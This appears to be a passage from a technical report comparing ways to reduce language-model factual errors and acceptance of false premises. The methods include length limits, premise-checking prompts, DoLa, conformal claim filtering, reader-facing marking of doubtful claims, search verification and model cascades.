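The word limit's effect varied widely by model. It raised DeepSeek-V3.2's rate from 3.3% to 24.7% but left Claude Sonnet 4.5's at zero. Part of the average rise of 8.9 points came from models no longer expressing doubt when they accepted the falsehood. Answers that accepted it with some doubt fell by about 2 points under the limit, so total acceptance, with or without doubt, rose by about 7 points.

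Loosening the word limit didn't help. In a second test on four of the models, every request also discouraged extra explanation. On average, 27% of answers accepted the falsehood with a 50-word limit, 28% with a 3,000-word limit and 17% with no limit. Three thousand words leave plenty of room for a correction, so lack of space can't be the main cause. A stated limit may instead make the model treat the request as a set of requirements to meet.

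### Giving the model room to object

A sensible prompt would therefore limit the answer's length but explicitly allow extra words for correcting a false assumption: "Answer in about 150 words. If the question assumes something false, point that out first. The correction doesn't count towards the limit."

There seems to be no clean test of prompts that ask for brevity and also invite the model to reject a false premise. None of the brief prompts that Le Jeune and colleagues used for Phare included that invitation. In the nearest test, Chen, Lin and colleagues took 134 requests with a false premise that Qwen3.5-9B had accepted, many of which set a length or format, and told the model to flag factual errors before starting the task. Qwen3.5-9B went from correcting none of the premises to challenging 20.5% of them, including answers that only expressed doubt. Llama-3.1-8B didn't improve (39.6%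 without the instruction and 38.1% with it). In a smaller test, random changes to Qwen's internal state also produced corrections 10% of the time, so part of its gain may come from disturbing the model in any way.

Permission worked better in a simpler setting without a length limit. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, asked models to explain why one drug was safer than another when both names referred to the same drug, such as acetaminophen and Tylenol. GPT-4o complied with all 50 requests. It rejected 31 when the prompt allowed it to refuse, and 47 when the prompt also told it to recall the facts about the drugs first. Permission alone hardly changed the Llama models' behaviour. Adding the recall instruction made Llama-3-8B refuse far more often, but mostly without giving the correct reason.

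The prompt should explicitly ask the model to check whether a claim is true. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested Minerva-7B, a small model, on 25 facts. The model made 18 errors when the question contained a false assumption, as in "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?" It made only one to four errors when the prompt presented the same falsehoods in other ways, such as stating them openly and then asking for the truth.

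Permission to object has a cost, because models also reject premises that are true. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, compared ways of catching false premises on four sets of questions. Methods that caught more of them generally did worse on ordinary questions. The team read 100 real user questions and found a false premise in about 13, so they weighted the scores as

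expected score = 0.13 × score on false-premise questions + 0.87 × score on ordinary questions

On this measure, simply answering the question scored best. A prompt that loses one point on ordinary questions has to gain 0.87 / 0.13 = 6.7 points on false-premise ones to offset the loss. If 30% of questions had a false premise, as might happen where users know little about medicine or law, a gain of 2.3 points would be enough. The weighting also treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which is wrong wherever a false premise could hurt someone. Before adopting the prompt, a tester should run it on both kinds of question in realistic proportions.

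### Changing how the model picks words

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and a decoding method picks one of those tokens. Nucleus sampling, a common method, draws at random from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, a threshold such as 0.9.

Factual-nucleus sampling, from *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (2022), shrinks that set as a sentence proceeds. The reasoning is that many words could open a true sentence, but once the sentence has named a person and a verb, few words can complete it correctly. For the t-th token of a sentence,

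p_t = max( ω, p × λ^(t−1) )

where λ sets how quickly p falls and ω is a floor that keeps the text from becoming too repetitive. At the next sentence, p returns to its starting value. With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, it changes like this:

| Token in the sentence | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 12 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

In the 2022 tests, this method struck a better balance than ordinary nucleus sampling between avoiding wrong names and keeping the text varied. The models tested predate today's chatbots, so the result is mainly of historical interest until someone repeats it on newer models.

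Reducing randomness helps only if the model's most probable token is the right one. If a model assigns 60% probability to the right year and spreads the rest over wrong years, always choosing the most probable year removes every error. But the same rule produces an error every time if a wrong year has 45% and the right one has 40%. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, the models accepted false premises even with randomness turned off, so reducing randomness could not have prevented those errors.

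DoLa, which Chuang and colleagues introduced as a way to improve factuality in the Llama models of the time, uses the model's layers instead. A model processes text through a stack of layers, and a program can read off a next-token prediction at any of them. DoLa favours tokens whose probability rises between an early layer and the last one, on the theory that later layers add factual knowledge. For each token it takes these steps:

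1. Read the predictions of the last layer and of several early layers.
2. Choose the early layer whose prediction differs most from the last layer's.
3. Discard any token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability in the last layer.
4. Score each remaining token by log(last-layer probability) − log(early-layer probability), and use these scores to pick the next token.

Suppose the question is which city is the capital of Australia, and the probabilities are as follows.

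| Token | Early layer | Last layer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 30% | 45% | 1.5 |
| Canberra | 5% | 40% | 8 |
| Kangaroo | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 100 |

Ordinary decoding would most often pick Sydney. DoLa scores Canberra higher because its probability rose more than Sydney's. Step 3 removes "Kangaroo", which would otherwise have won because it had the highest ratio.

Chen, Lin and colleagues tested DoLa on the same 134 requests in 2026 and compared it with their own steering method. Their method measures how the model's internal state differs between correcting a false claim and going along with it, then adds that difference to the internal state while the model writes.

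| Method | Qwen3.5-9B corrects | Llama-3.1-8B corrects | Qwen's running time | Qwen's MMLU-Pro score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0% | 39.6% | 1.00× | 77.6% |
| Fact-checking instruction | 20.5% | 38.1% | 1.00× | 78.9% |
| DoLa | 34.3% | 50.8% | 2.26× | 75.9% |
| Steering | 58.2% | 53.7% | 1.00× | 61.0% |

DoLa also more than doubled the memory Qwen needed. Its small loss on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, could easily be chance, because the team used only 233 of the benchmark's questions. The steering method's 17-point loss there is too large to be chance, though Llama's score rose with the same method. Both methods need access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial services.

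These results show whether a model corrects its user, but not whether DoLa makes the model's own claims more accurate. A tester could check this by having one open model write biographies with and without DoLa, then comparing precision at similar numbers of claims.

### Filtering a draft claim by claim

A filter can target doubtful claims more directly than a word limit can. A program splits the draft into atomic claims, scores each one, and drops or marks those below a threshold. The score could be the share of extra sampled answers that agree with the claim, or a second model's estimate of how likely the claim is to be true.

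The threshold is hard to guess, so conformal methods use labelled examples to set one that limits how often any false claim survives. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) describes an early version, Mohri and Hashimoto's conformal factuality, as making answers less specific until they are very likely to be correct. The simplest way to make an answer less specific is to drop claims.

Suppose a tester has 19 past drafts in which people have checked every claim. For each draft, the tester records the highest score that any false claim received, or zero if it had no false claims. For an 80% guarantee, the tester sorts these 19 numbers from lowest to highest and takes the 16th, since (19 + 1) × 0.8 = 16. If that number is 0.70, the filter drops every claim in a new draft that scores 0.70 or less. For a 90% guarantee, the tester takes the 18th number, say 0.85.

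| Claim | Score | In fact | 80% guarantee | 90% guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | true | keep | keep |
| 2 | 0.95 | true | keep | keep |
| 3 | 0.95 | true | keep | keep |
| 4 | 0.90 | true | keep | keep |
| 5 | 0.85 | true | keep | drop |
| 6 | 0.80 | true | keep | drop |
| 7 | 0.70 | true | drop | drop |
| 8 | 0.60 | false | drop | drop |
| 9 | 0.50 | true | drop | drop |
| 10 | 0.35 | false | drop | drop |

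Both versions remove the two false claims. The first also loses two of the eight correct claims, and the second loses four.

The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. If the new draft comes from the same source as the other 19, the score of its highest-scoring false claim is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The chance that this score is at or below the 16th-lowest of the 19 old scores is therefore at least 16/20, and whenever it is, the filter removes every false claim.

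The guarantee holds only if new questions resemble the labelled ones and the labels are correct. It also holds only on average, so a filter with a 90% guarantee could leave 99% of drafts about famous people free of errors, but only 60% of those about obscure people. An empty answer counts as a success, so testers should always report how much text the filter keeps.

How much survives depends on how well the score separates true claims from false ones. Suppose every draft has eight correct claims and two false ones, and that scores follow a bell curve of the same width for each kind. The share of correct claims that the filter keeps is then:

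| Scorer's AUROC | 80% guarantee | 90% guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 24% | 14% |
| 0.915 | 75% | 62% |
| 0.966 | 91% | 83% |

*Actionable Hallucination Detection* (Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, 2026) studied a related task, in which Qwen3-4B filled in the fields of software tools, such as the date of a flight. It tested how well different scores caught values that the user had never supplied. Two scores based on the model's uncertainty, one of them semantic entropy, had AUROCs of only 0.64 and 0.67, because the model gave invented values with high confidence. A second model trained as a judge reached 0.915, and an add-on that used the first model's internal states reached 0.966. If prose claims behave similarly, a filter based only on the model's uncertainty would discard most of a good answer.

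The same tests show why the labelled examples have to match the new questions. On unfamiliar tools, both uncertainty scores fell to chance or slightly below. For another model, Llama-xLAM-2-8B, the judge's AUROC fell from 0.903 to 0.630. The guarantee for a threshold set on the familiar tools would no longer have held.

### Hiding doubtful claims or marking them

Once a filter has found the doubtful claims, the developer has to decide what readers see. Do and Geyer tested five versions with 148 IBM employees, who each read four ChatGPT biographies of little-known people in one of those versions. On average, 43% of the claims in the biographies were false. Participants then judged whether a statement about the person was correct, and they could check it through a link to Wikipedia.

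| Version | Trust in the system (1 to 5) | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.22 | 78% |
| Doubtful claims highlighted | 3.23 | 66% |
| Reliable claims highlighted | 3.31 | 78% |
| Doubtful claims removed, with a mark at each gap | 3.87 | 86% |
| Doubtful claims made vaguer | 3.87 | 90% |

People trusted the last two versions more than the other three. Readers of those two versions were also better at judging statements than people who saw doubtful claims highlighted, but their advantage over readers of the unchanged text wasn't statistically significant. Highlighting doubtful claims didn't lead more people to open the Wikipedia link. 37% opened it, compared with 58% for the unchanged version, though this difference could be due to chance.

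The higher trust was justified here, because the researchers used human labels to find the false claims and edited the vague versions by hand. An automatic filter makes mistakes. The average biography had about 15 false claims and 19 correct ones. If a filter removed 80% of the false claims and 20% of the correct ones, about 16% of the remaining claims would still be false, and readers would no longer see the most obvious errors, which warn them that an answer is unreliable. Repeating the study with an automatic filter would show whether people trust such answers too much.

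Vague wording can also make a false claim harder to check. In Do and Geyer's example, "moving to Paris in 1950" becomes "moving to another country in the 1950s". That fixes a wrong city or year, but if the man never moved abroad, the sentence is still false.

### Checking with a search or a second model

A search can catch errors that a model states consistently and confidently, which a check based on the model's own uncertainty would miss. But the checker may treat a failed search as proof that a claim is false.

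Wang and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash, with web search, rejected 94% of the false premises in one set of factual questions, but also 24% of the true ones. On cancer questions, it rejected 96% of the false premises and 69% of the true ones. If each question had one premise and 13% of the premises were false, only 37% of the premises it rejected in the first set would be false, and only 17% in the second.

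More evidence didn't always improve the verdicts. On the factual questions, Llama-3-8B accepted 23% of true premises with no documents, 44% with the four most relevant passages and 13% with all the passages available. Letting Gemini reason before its verdict mostly made it reject more true premises. These tests cover premises rather than claims in a draft, but a draft checker must also decide what to do when it finds no evidence. It should therefore have three possible verdicts (supported, contradicted and not found), and it should remove only contradicted claims without further checking. It can mark the claims it found no evidence about, or pass them to a person.

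A program can also pass a question to a stronger model when a weaker one appears uncertain. Zhang and colleagues did this for short factual answers, using wordiness as the sign of uncertainty. Their program sends each question to the cheapest model first. If the answer is longer than three tokens, the program discards it and sends the question to the next model up. It stops at the first concise answer or at the strongest model.

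When Gemma 2 9B answered first and Gemini 1.5 Pro was the second model, about 37% of questions went on to Gemini. If a Gemini call cost 20 times as much as a Gemma call, the pair would cost 1 + 0.37 × 20 = 8.4 units per question, compared with 20 for Gemini alone. In all three pairs of models tested, switching to the second model when the first gave a wordy answer produced better answers than choosing between the models at random for the same cost.

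The second model tends to struggle with the same questions, though. Gemini was verbose on about 18% of all questions, but the published averages imply a rate of about 32% on those that Gemma passed to it. A stronger model is therefore less reliable on the questions it receives than on questions overall. To use the trigger on long answers, a developer could turn each doubtful claim in a draft into a short question, such as what year someone was appointed, and check whether the reply is wordy. This method would need its own test.

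### Comparing the options

The studies measured different things, so the figures below show the kind of trade-off each option involves but can't be used to rank the options. The figures in the word-limit and filtering rows come from the calculations above.

| Option | Error removed | Correct content lost | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 200 words instead of 500 | 6.4 of 9.5 false claims | 53.6 of 90.5 correct claims | None |
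| Permission to reject the premise | GPT-4o refused 31 of 50 false requests, up from 0 | Some true premises rejected | One sentence in the prompt |
| DoLa | Qwen3.5-9B corrected 34% of premises it had accepted | Little on MMLU-Pro | 2.3 times the time and memory |
| Conformal filter, scorer with AUROC of 0.915 | All false claims in 90% of drafts | 38% of correct claims | Labelled drafts and a score for every claim |
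| Web search on premises | 94% of false premises rejected | 24% of true premises rejected | A search for each premise |
| Switching when an answer is wordy | Better answers than random switching at equal cost | Not measured | Strong model on about a third of questions |

To choose between them, a tester should run each option on the same questions and count the false claims removed, the correct claims lost and the money spent. A useful summary is the number of correct claims lost per false claim removed, which is 8.4 for the word limit and about 1.6 for the filter. Part of that gap comes from differences between the drafts. Random deletion would lose 9.5 correct claims per false claim removed on the biographies used for the word limit, and 4 on the ten-claim drafts used for the filter. The filter still improves on random deletion by much more than the word limit does.

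Someone who can change only the prompt could reasonably start with a moderate length limit that leaves the model room to object, provided that they include ordinary questions when they test it. If errors would have serious consequences, a claim filter that uses a good outside judge looks more promising, and it can send claims it can't settle to a search.

A system that removes claims also has to join the ones that remain. If a model rewrites them as smooth prose, readers can't see where text was removed, so a biography that lost half its claims can look as complete as one that lost none. The model can also add linking claims that the filter never scored, such as "as a result" between two events that merely followed each other. In a small design study before the main experiment, Do and Geyer interviewed six people, most of whom preferred a short mark wherever text was missing, partly so that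 they would know something had been removed. A safer system would keep these marks and run the filter again on the final text.
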